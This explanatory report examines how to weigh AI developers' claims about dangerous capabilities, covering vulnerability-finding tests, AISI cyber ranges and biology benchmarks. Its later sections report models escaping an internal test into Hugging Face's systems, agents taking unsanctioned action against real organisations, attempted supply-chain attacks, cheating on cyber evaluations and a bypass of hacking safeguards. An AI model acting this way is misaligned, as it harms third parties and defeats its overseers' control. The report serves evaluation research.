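Suppose a roofer who makes money from repairs inspects your roof and tells you that it leaks. The roof may leak all the same, and you could check by putting a bucket in the attic and waiting for rain. If you can't check, the roofer's motive matters because you must decide how far to trust the roofer. It would matter a great deal if you learned that this roofer finds a leak in every roof.

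The same reasoning applies to AI models, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it raises a novice's chance of success at some weapons-related task by at least 10 percentage points compared with using the internet alone. Before hearing from the developer, you think there is a 30% chance that its new model is dangerous. Among 1,000 such models, you would expect 300 to be dangerous and 700 not to be.

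If the developer would call its model dangerous either way, you will hear 1,000 warnings, and 300 of them will be true. Your estimate should stay at 30%. But suppose the developer would give the warning 90% of the time when it is true and 45% of the time when it is false. You will then hear 270 true warnings and 315 false ones, so the chance that any one of them is true is 270 out of 585, or about 46%. Written as a formula, this is Bayes' rule:

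> P(dangerous, given the warning) = (0.90 × 0.30) / (0.90 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.70) ≈ 0.46

Only the ratio between the rates of true and false warnings matters. A company that gave the warning less often, 20% of the time when it was true and 10% when it was false, would also raise your estimate from 30% to 46%. A company with a motive to exaggerate gives false warnings more often, which brings the ratio closer to one and leaves your estimate closer to 30%.

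If the estimated chance that a model is dangerous starts at 30%, a warning from its developer can't lower it unless the developer is more likely to warn about harmless models than about dangerous ones. People often compare AI companies to the boy who cried wolf but, as Ingram points out, they tend to forget that the wolf did come. The villagers were right to learn nothing from the boy's shouting, but they mistakenly treated it as evidence that there was no wolf.

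The same developer's denials are more informative than its warnings. It would deny danger in 30 of the 300 dangerous models and 385 of the 700 harmless ones, so a denial lowers the chance of danger from 30% to about 7%. For a developer eager to release its models, admissions are more informative than denials. If it would admit danger in 40% of dangerous models and wrongly in 2% of harmless ones, an admission would raise the chance to about 90%, while a denial would lower it only to 21%.

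Nobody knows these rates for any real company, and much of the dispute about marketing is over what they are. Some evidence suggests that Anthropic doesn't always give the strongest warning. For example, it judged that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, and it published a virology score lower than its older model's. But a company that wanted to seem both powerful and careful might do the same, so this evidence rules out only the crudest version of the charge that its warnings are marketing.

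### What makes a warning worth more

Warnings are more informative when false ones are rarer. If the developer in the example gave false warnings 15% of the time instead of 45%, a warning would raise your estimate to 72%.

A developer's warning could be more credible if it leads to losses that the company expects and an exaggerator would rather avoid. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of business to the June export order, but if the company didn't foresee this when it wrote its system card, the loss is weak evidence that the card was sincere. Developers now know that such orders are possible, so making up a warning has been riskier since then. The unpopular filters and the data retention are better evidence, because Anthropic chose them. Withholding a model is harder to interpret, because the company loses a lot if the model is ready to sell but very little if it is unfinished or too expensive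 to run, and outsiders may not be able to tell which is the case.

A detailed description is also more credible, because the company risks being shown to be wrong. Anthropic's biology warnings lack detail, as an anonymous biologist complained in a June 2026 guest post, *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist couldn't see the inputs, settings, outputs or marking of several tests in the system card, and so couldn't judge whether they measured biological risk. The biologist therefore looked at BioMysteryBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis that Anthropic lets outsiders inspect, and reported finding several mistakes within an hour. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes were from a mouse. Another described a sample as contaminated with a particular bacterium, but the biologist found only a fungus in it.

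If these mistakes are real, they are a reason to doubt that Anthropic's unpublished tests were made carefully. They don't suggest that its models are weaker than it says, because wrong answer keys lower a good model's score more often than they raise it. The biologist had not checked every question, and said that some of the criticisms might be mistaken and that the unpublished tests could be "perfectly fine".

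The critics have interests too. Mechanize, which builds training environments and tests for AI developers, sponsored the blog that carried the post, and the biologist quoted the company's essays at length to argue that technology advances gradually. Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as a political adviser. These interests don't make the critics' arguments wrong, just as Anthropic's motives don't make its warnings wrong. Whatever anyone's motives, people with access to the benchmark can check the claim about mouse genes by looking up the genes.

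This kind of openness is difficult in biology, because publishing a test of weapons knowledge could spread that knowledge. A company can still state how many people took part, what baseline it used and how often the model was wrong. Khlaaf objected to the earlier Mythos announcement partly because Anthropic gave no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing security tools, neither of which would have helped an attacker.

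Legal penalties discourage false descriptions, as other consequences of lying do, if a regulator can detect the falsehood. SB 53, for instance, allows fines against large developers that break the commitments in their published safety frameworks, according to Anthropic.

Other people's agreement adds the most when they have checked for themselves and their interests differ from the developer's. Suppose a second organisation tests the model independently and is also twice as likely to call it dangerous if it is dangerous as if it isn't. Its agreement would raise your estimate from 46% to 63%. If it had only read the system card and repeated the conclusion, your estimate should stay at 46%, however many organisations did the same. A warning should count for even more if it is confirmed by the tests of a rival that would prefer to call the model ordinary, or of a critic who expected to find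 hype, because they are less likely to agree by mistake.

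## What happened when claims about hacking ability were tested?

Claims about hacking are among the easiest claims about dangerous capabilities to check, and in 2026 many people checked one. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public because of the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) and developing exploits (working attacks that use those flaws).

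Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three that the maintainers had since repaired. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. The third was a set of flaws in the core of Linux that the model combined to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

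For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which works like a fingerprint of a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can check that the two match. The company therefore can't later falsely claim to have found something in April.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use so they could fix their software before other people had similar models.

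OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic on a podcast of using fear to market its model Mythos, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. At about the same time, OpenAI was restricting access to its own hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Altman's accusation was about Anthropic's motives, so no test of Mythos could confirm or refute it.

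Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute wanted test results that compared the model with existing tools and gave its false-positive rate, meaning how often it reports a flaw that isn't there. Bruce Schneier and David Lie made a similar point in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, calling the published examples a "highlight reel". Anthropic had disclosed that its security contractors agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings in a sample of 198 findings, but this didn't show how many false alarms the model had raised.

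Others doubted that the ability was new. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* points out that Anthropic had already credited an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 such flaws. On one well-known benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, an improvement that hardly makes Mythos Preview a different kind of model.

### Flaws that someone has already found

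The most popular objection came from an experiment by Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE. He took flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave the relevant code to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that could give an outsider complete control of a server. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models detected it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight models identified the whole problem, while another labeled the code robust.

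These results show that much of the analysis didn't require Mythos Preview. But Fort had given each model the one function, or self-contained piece of the program, that contained the flaw, along with some explanation of what it did, so the models didn't have to search the program for it. The test also didn't show how the models would assess the same function after it was repaired, a question a reader soon raised online.

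Fort tried it with six of the models, running each three times on both versions. They reported a vulnerability in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Three of the models reported a vulnerability in the repaired code every time. They had described the original flaw correctly, so they weren't guessing, but they couldn't be relied on to tell dangerous code from safe code. Harding and Sharadin's check for whether a model is really doing a task would have caught this. It involves changing the part of the input that matters and seeing whether the answer changes.

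False alarms matter much more in a search of a whole program than in a test on a single function. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one of them has a serious flaw. A model that always flags the flawed function, but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, will produce about 1,000 alarms, of which one is real. The same model would get a perfect score on a test that included only the flawed function.

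*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, tested how much the narrowing helped. Semgrep gave five publicly available models the whole file containing each flaw, eight times per model, and then just the function. With the whole OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 identified the wrong function every time. With the function alone, it identified at least two of the three parts of the flaw in all eight attempts. On the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 found the right function and part of the mechanism in two of eight attempts with the whole file, and in all eight with the function alone. Even providing the right file was a big hint, since an operating system has thousands of files. Semgrep didn't test Mythos Preview, so the results show that the search is hard, but not how much better Mythos Preview is at it.

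Semgrep had used a deliberately simple prompt, and better elicitation changed the results. Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, described a program that has a cheap model write notes on each file, look for flaws, and then challenge its own findings over several rounds. With this setup, most of the small models found the FreeBSD flaw in at least two of three runs when given the whole file, and almost none of them flagged the repaired version.

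AISLE then ran the program over the entire core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. It produced hundreds of possible bugs, and AISLE reviewed the 30 or 40 ranked highest. Several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another that appeared to be about 26 years old. All of AISLE's scans and experiments that weekend cost less than $100.

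So a cheap model can search a whole program if the software around it is good and somebody checks the results, but it will still miss some flaws. AISLE had tuned its prompts for common kinds of memory error, and none of the models it tried could detect some of the flaws it had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

Neither experiment included building a working attack. Fort asked the small models how they would get round one practical obstacle to exploiting the FreeBSD flaw. None proposed the method Mythos Preview had used, though some suggested alternatives that Fort thought plausible but hadn't run. AISLE sells a security system that can use any company's models, so it benefits if people believe the system matters more than the model. But it published its transcripts and the awkward result about the repaired code.

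### The UK institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and has no product to sell, tested Mythos Preview. In its narrower tests, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden text called a flag. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level tasks. No model had completed any of these tasks before April 2025.

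A real attack combines many such skills, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must take over step by step. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

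The ranges are easier than most real targets because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks by itself, but couldn't say for sure whether the model could break into well-defended ones.

These results went out of date within weeks, when AISI received a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the new checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The checkpoint also solved AISI's six longest single tasks on every attempt. Each of those tasks would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. By then AISI was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the model's limits.

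OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* concluded that the two models were equally capable on such tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, explains that people who called the models equal were often using results from the earlier checkpoint, while Anthropic's partners had a stronger one. Scores on many of the benchmarks were also too close to the maximum to distinguish the two models.

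Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test the ability to build exploits, into one index. It estimated that the partners' version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

Open-weight models trailed Mythos Preview by more on complete attacks than Fort's April results had suggested. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested, performed about as well on single tasks as Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. On the ranges, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI thought its setup probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly. Such a lead lasts months rather than years,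 and defenders have to make their repairs in that time.

### Counting the repairs

People had to check the reported flaws to learn whether Mythos Preview had really found thousands of serious ones in the world's software, because tests on simulated networks couldn't show that. On 22 May Anthropic published figures in an update with the same title as the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real, and 62.4% to be both real and as serious as the model had rated them.

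This partly answered Khlaaf. About one in ten of the reviewed reports was a false alarm, a far better result than the small models achieved on the repaired FreeBSD code, although the two tests are very different. However, Anthropic's definition of a true positive is generous, since it includes findings that duplicate another report or that the maintainers decide not to fix. The 62.4% is also more modest than the model's own ratings, which produced the large numbers in the headlines. Still, the reviewers had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws in open-source software alone, and Anthropic expected the total to reach nearly 3,900 if the remaining findings were confirmed at the same rate.

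Khlaaf's other request, for a comparison with existing tools, is harder to satisfy. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Epoch AI tracked 21 notable organisations and found that their published high- and critical-severity flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But free usage led these organisations to search much harder than before, and nobody had given an older model the same budget and the same code. Epoch AI therefore thought it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws.

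The closest thing to a fair comparison was a test on curl, a program for transferring data that other AI tools had already scanned. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities, and the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Curl is only one program, and it has been audited very carefully, so other projects are probably not all as clean. But the result suggests that any good model could have found some of the flaws in the April announcement if somebody had paid for the search.

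Anthropic's researchers have since shifted their emphasis. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and join those attacks together. The evidence for this part of the claim is much stronger. According to Schneier and Lie, Mythos Preview built 181 usable attacks from a set of Firefox vulnerabilities, while Anthropic's previous flagship built two. In a later post on Schneier on Security, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called it "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Even if he is right, the model could still be much better at exploiting them.

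Schneier also thought there was "something fishy" about how few of the flaws had been fixed. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic attributed the low number to overworked volunteers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

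Garrity also calculated that only 0.8% of the project's 26,153 findings had been fixed. This figure does not measure the model's accuracy, because nine in ten of the findings had not yet reached a maintainer. The 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn are a better reason for doubt, since they outnumber the fixes in the ledger. Fixes are slow to arrive, but they are about the strongest evidence available, because a maintainer with no stake in Anthropic's reputation has looked at the code and changed it.

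### The export order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In the system card, Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had evaluated on cyber tasks, though only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview at skills like building exploits. On 12 June, a government order took both models offline. Anthropic suspected that somebody had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. It replied that other public models could also find the flaws uncovered this way.

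Anthropic declared one of its models too dangerous to release, and in April it stressed how many flaws that model had found that everyone else had missed. Critics answered that small public models could find the same flaws. By June, with its product offline, Anthropic was making the critics' argument about the model's successor, explaining that what somebody had done with it was nothing special.

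The two positions are compatible. A model that finds a few minor flaws may also be capable of more difficult attacks. Epoch AI's review includes scores on a benchmark of complete attacks by the security company Irregular, in which Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of its runs and Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's best widely available model, finished 16.6%. Mythos 5 was therefore well ahead of that public model in general, whatever the June demonstration involved. The order also seems to have been a response to a weakness in the safeguards, which can be worrying even if the first person to exploit it gains nothing valuable.

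Anthropic's narrower claim, that other models could find the same flaws, was testable in the same way as Fort's and Semgrep's. A test would have meant giving several public models the same code, without hints about where to look, and counting the real flaws they found and the false alarms. Outsiders couldn't do this without knowing what the demonstration had been. The government lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic made promises about its future conduct, so lifting it didn't settle what the model could do.

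### Hugging Face and GPT-6 Astra

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into Hugging Face's systems, giving OpenAI unplanned evidence of the models' hacking ability. In one respect this was better evidence than any cyber range could give, because Hugging Face is a real company and no tester had planted flaws in its network for the models to find. But one break-in doesn't give a success rate or show how the models would do against a bank or an army.

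The result also counts against the theory that developers always exaggerate, because OpenAI had underestimated the model. OpenAI would have had no reason to be surprised if it were only pretending to have dangerous models.

AISI disclosed a similar accident, in which AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through the software or suppliers it relies on.

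OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra in September was a bolder claim than Anthropic's in April, because Critical means a model can attack well-protected systems without human help or invent new kinds of attack. Finishing The Last Ones wouldn't show that Astra can do either, since nobody defends its simulated network. AISI had said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intruders, and a test of the Critical rating would need something like them. In September, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, but that finding is mostly about what Astra tends to do unasked rather than the abilities OpenAI rated.

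### An exploit runs or it doesn't

All these disputes moved faster than arguments about weapons because a computer can check most of the work. A tester can copy a vulnerable program onto an isolated machine, let the model attack it, and see within minutes whether the attack works. If it fails, the tester can restore the copy and try again a thousand times. Nobody is hurt as long as the machine really is isolated, and a sceptic can repeat the experiment without trusting the first tester.

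Benchmarks can also include the control that Fort's first experiment lacked. In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 old vulnerabilities, a model must crash a program by using a particular flaw. The crash counts only if the same input does not crash the repaired version.

Such checks can still go wrong. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a captured flag doesn't prove that the model took the intended route. A failed attack may only mean that the model had too small a budget or wasn't trying. And an exploit that works on a copy may fail on the real system if a defender notices it.

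Despite these problems, the public knew within about two months that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network and that it was much better than earlier models at building exploits. Testers have no comparable way to try out a biological weapon safely in a realistic setting, and even the steps that a laboratory could safely imitate take weeks and need skilled people. Testers usually start with a written exam to find out whether a model could help with such a weapon.

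## What do tests of weapons-relevant knowledge measure?

An exam about weapons can itself be dangerous, because anyone who reads the questions and answer key learns from them. Test writers avoid this by asking about knowledge that is close to the hazardous kind. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Some questions cover research that a more dangerous project would build on, and others cover a neighbouring topic or one component of something harmful. The idea is that a model that can't answer these probably can't answer the dangerous questions either.

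Academics and technical consultants worked out how an attacker might proceed, then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Specialists removed anything they thought sensitive, and lawyers checked the set against US export controls. The set cost more than $200,000 and had 4,157 questions. Researchers now use a slightly smaller version. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, lists about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so a computer can mark the answers, and a model that guesses scores about 25%.

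Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions from WMDP because they were too sensitive to publish, and privately tested two open-weight models on them. Both models did about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones. When the researchers altered the models to remove hazardous knowledge, a process known as unlearning, scores on both sets fell together. WMDP therefore seems a fair substitute for questions that nobody should publish, at least for these two models. But the withheld questions were also multiple-choice, so this doesn't show that scores on either set predict what anyone could make.

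Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, worry that questions about harmless substitutes for dangerous pathogens can mislead. Public sources contain less about laboratory work with a tightly controlled pathogen than with a common laboratory bacterium, but they may contain a lot about the pathogen's history as a weapon. A model could therefore know more or less about the pathogen than its answers about the substitute suggest. Their own benchmark names real pathogens and limits the danger by having no answer key. It has 1,010 open-ended prompts, and in a pilot 15 experts each marked 200 to 400 of one model's answers by hand. Few developers could afford that much expert marking for every version of every model.

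### An exam for virologists

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which is meant to test something closer to laboratory work than textbook facts. A typical question describes a virology experiment that has gone wrong, often with a picture, and asks why or what to do next, as the yeast student might.

Sixty-eight virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed them without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. The questions cover methods that could be misused, but SecureBio left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

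To get a human baseline, SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research experience, and nearly six years on average. It gave each of them only questions in the areas they had named as their specialities, but they still averaged only 22.1%.

That is better than it sounds, because the marking is strict. In the multiple-response format, a question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. If someone has a 78% chance of judging each of six statements correctly, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is 0.78⁶, or about 22%. With a 92% chance per statement, it is about 61%. Guessing would get less than 2%, so a VCT score of 60% is very different from a WMDP score of 60%.

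Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. OpenAI's o3 later scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the virologists on questions matched to their specialities. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. In its system card for the later model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports scores of 58% for that model and 59% for Mythos 5.

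The comparison is complicated because the answer key is the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio thinks models are good at finding that consensus because they have read so much of what experts write, while any one virologist sometimes departs from it. Models also consistently disagreed with the key on a few questions, and SecureBio began to wonder how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

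The UK government's AI Security Institute found much the same thing with its own questions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private tests, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experimental design and laboratory techniques. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In relative terms, the models of 2022 scored about 40% below the biologists and the best models of 2025 about 60% above them, which puts the best biology score at about 61%.

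### When every model passes

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, examined the tests that eight AI companies were reporting in June 2025. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common were VCT, WMDP and LAB-Bench, which covers general biological research. WMDP and LAB-Bench were already largely saturated. A test is saturated when it no longer separates one good model from another, usually because the models all get nearly everything right. VCT had not yet reached that point, and Ho and Berg thought it by far the most informative of the three. WMDP's questions often reminded them of a science quiz.

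xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had apparently published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk. Outsiders filled some of the gaps. The research institute RAND, for example, had covered more than 30 models across several analyses, but outside tests came less often than new models.

Since then, WMDP has become even less useful for ranking models. In 2024, Li and colleagues' two models got 65.5% and 76.3% on the biology questions. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores between 78% and 86% for four open-weight models, one of them a fairly small model Meta built for writing code.

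VCT is also losing its ability to rank the best models, even though they still get about 40% of it wrong. When Anthropic updated the software it uses to run the test, Opus 5 went from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 went from 56% to 59%, so the two models swapped places. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. The scores alone don't show how many of the remaining errors come from the models and how many from the answer key.

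SecureBio has written other tests in the same style, and developers of open-weight models have started to publish results on them. The most recent results are in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with twelve other models.

| Test | What it asks about | Experts | Best of 13 open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, 2026 version, questions without images | Troubleshooting in virology | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
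| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of special concern | 31% | 61% (Beam) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory methods | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | Research problems that need rare expertise | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

Except for VCT, the expert figures are slightly generous to the experts, because SecureBio says only that they exceed the typical expert's score. Even the weakest model got 48.3% on the pathogen test. The top five were within one percentage point, or one question on a 100-question test. These tests can still distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but they can't show that Beam knows more about pathogens than its closest rivals.

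### Answering, planning and doing

A test has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure. VCT is a good test of whether a model can give a virologist useful advice, but a much weaker test of whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, which is what people often take it to measure.

Li and colleagues thought from the start that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to put its knowledge together in the right order. The arithmetic that makes VCT hard also applies to a long project. If a project needs 20 correct decisions in a row, and a model gets each one right 92% of the time, it will get all 20 right about 19% of the time. A user who notices mistakes and tries again will do much better, but noticing them often takes the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

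Several results suggest that a model can be good at answering questions but worse at carrying out a plan. AISI found that models could look up the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small circle of DNA, but struggled to join them in the correct order. Beam came first on the pathogen test but eleventh of 13 on a DNA design task that required software tools. That task had only ten target sequences, and Beam solved each at least once in three tries, so its problem was reliability. Mythos 5.1 scored far above the experts on VCT, but Anthropic's reviewers found that some quantities in its plans were off by a factor of ten or more and some figures were guesses.

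Test questions can also be unrealistic. In ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench, the model has to find a mistake that was inserted into published laboratory instructions. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct version.

For reasons like these, testers have been adding tasks in which a model has to use software and complete several steps. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduces SecureBio's set of such tasks, argues that short questions are no longer enough now that models can use tools. But Anthropic plans to drop one of SecureBio's computer-based DNA design tests because it increasingly doubts that a design that scores well would work biologically. The automatic marking can pass a design that would fail in a laboratory and reject one that would succeed.

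These tests also involve no hands-on work. Some laboratory skill comes only from practice, and a well-equipped virology laboratory is expensive and hard to put together without attracting notice. Ho and Berg take both objections seriously but don't think they settle the matter, because virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as a much bigger obstacle than the others, and quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg concluded in 2025 that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but couldn't rule it out, and that Anthropic was therefore largely right to take precautions. The tests have since become harder and the scores higher, but Anthropic still calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for judging the risk, which trials with people measure more directly.

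### Chemical and nuclear weapons

Chemistry gets less attention than biology. WMDP's chemistry questions are based on a list of the stages of an attack, from getting the materials to using the weapon. The four models in Meta's report scored between 65% and 77% on them. Li and colleagues explain that such a score implies less than it seems to, because an attacker can't rely on the large chemical suppliers, and reactions that need careful control are much harder to carry out outside a proper laboratory. An attacker whose model can explain the chemistry can still face both problems.

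Experts disagree on how good the explanations are. Anthropic describes three chemistry experts' ratings of Mythos 5.1. Two thought its help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. The third rated it zero, which on Anthropic's scale means it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

Despite its name, WMDP has no nuclear questions. The United States classifies much of what is known about designing nuclear weapons, so a public test can't cover it, and only people with security clearances can judge the answers properly. In 2025, Anthropic left testing for nuclear knowledge to the US National Nuclear Security Administration and didn't publish the results, so outsiders had no score to assess. A nuclear test would also be a weaker measure of danger than a biological one, because a good explanation of uranium enrichment, to use Musheno's example, is little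 use to someone without centrifuges.

### What a high score does show

A model that scores 86% on questions where guessing would score 25% either has much of the knowledge they cover or has seen the answers. WMDP has been public since 2024, so models may well have seen its answers. That poorly explains AISI's results, because AISI's questions are private. When models beat experts on several tests by different authors, including tests with private questions, the simplest explanation is that the models have the knowledge.

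Models have this knowledge whether or not the developer mentions it. Meta published no scores on such tests with Llama 4, but it did in its later report on the coding model, where Llama 4 Maverick, included for comparison, scored 86.4% on WMDP's biology questions, the highest of the four models. Reflection AI likewise tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it could do without permission because the model's weights are open. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 52% on VCT's text questions, the same as Beam.

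Companies can describe similar scores very differently. Reflection AI rates Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited", meaning that Beam adds little to what comparable open-weight models already make possible. Anthropic counts Mythos 5.1's 58% as part of the evidence that the model may have crossed CB-1. The two companies used different versions of VCT, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but both models scored more than twice as high as the experts.

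Lowering such a score requires changing the model, since describing the model differently has no effect on the score. When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to one of their two models, its score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, and it also lost a good deal of ordinary virology knowledge.

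## How much do models help people with written planning and design?

A model that answers virology questions well may still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people by grading the work they do with it. In the simplest design, researchers give everyone the same written task and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the model. Graders then mark the work without knowing who had the model. If one group does better by more than chance would explain, the model made the difference. For example, forty students could write plans for saving a dying yeast culture without touching a flask. The design is cheap, and fairly safe for weapons-related tasks, because nobody makes anything.

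### Two trials from 2024

Early trials found little evidence that models help with planning. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 36 experts, students and novices plan a hypothetical attack in small teams. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two models. Teams with one model scored slightly worse than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models were public versions, and participants struggled with their refusals, so the poor results could have come from the models' limited abilities or from their safeguards.

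OpenAI reduced this problem by using a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports its trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, experts with access to GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant either.

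GPT-4 may still have helped. If 25 experts had the model and 25 didn't, and individual scores typically varied by about 2 points around the average, the two groups would have to differ by about 1.1 points for the result to be statistically significant. A trial of this size would miss a real gain of 0.88 points about two times in three. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because models have improved so much.

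### Novices with several models

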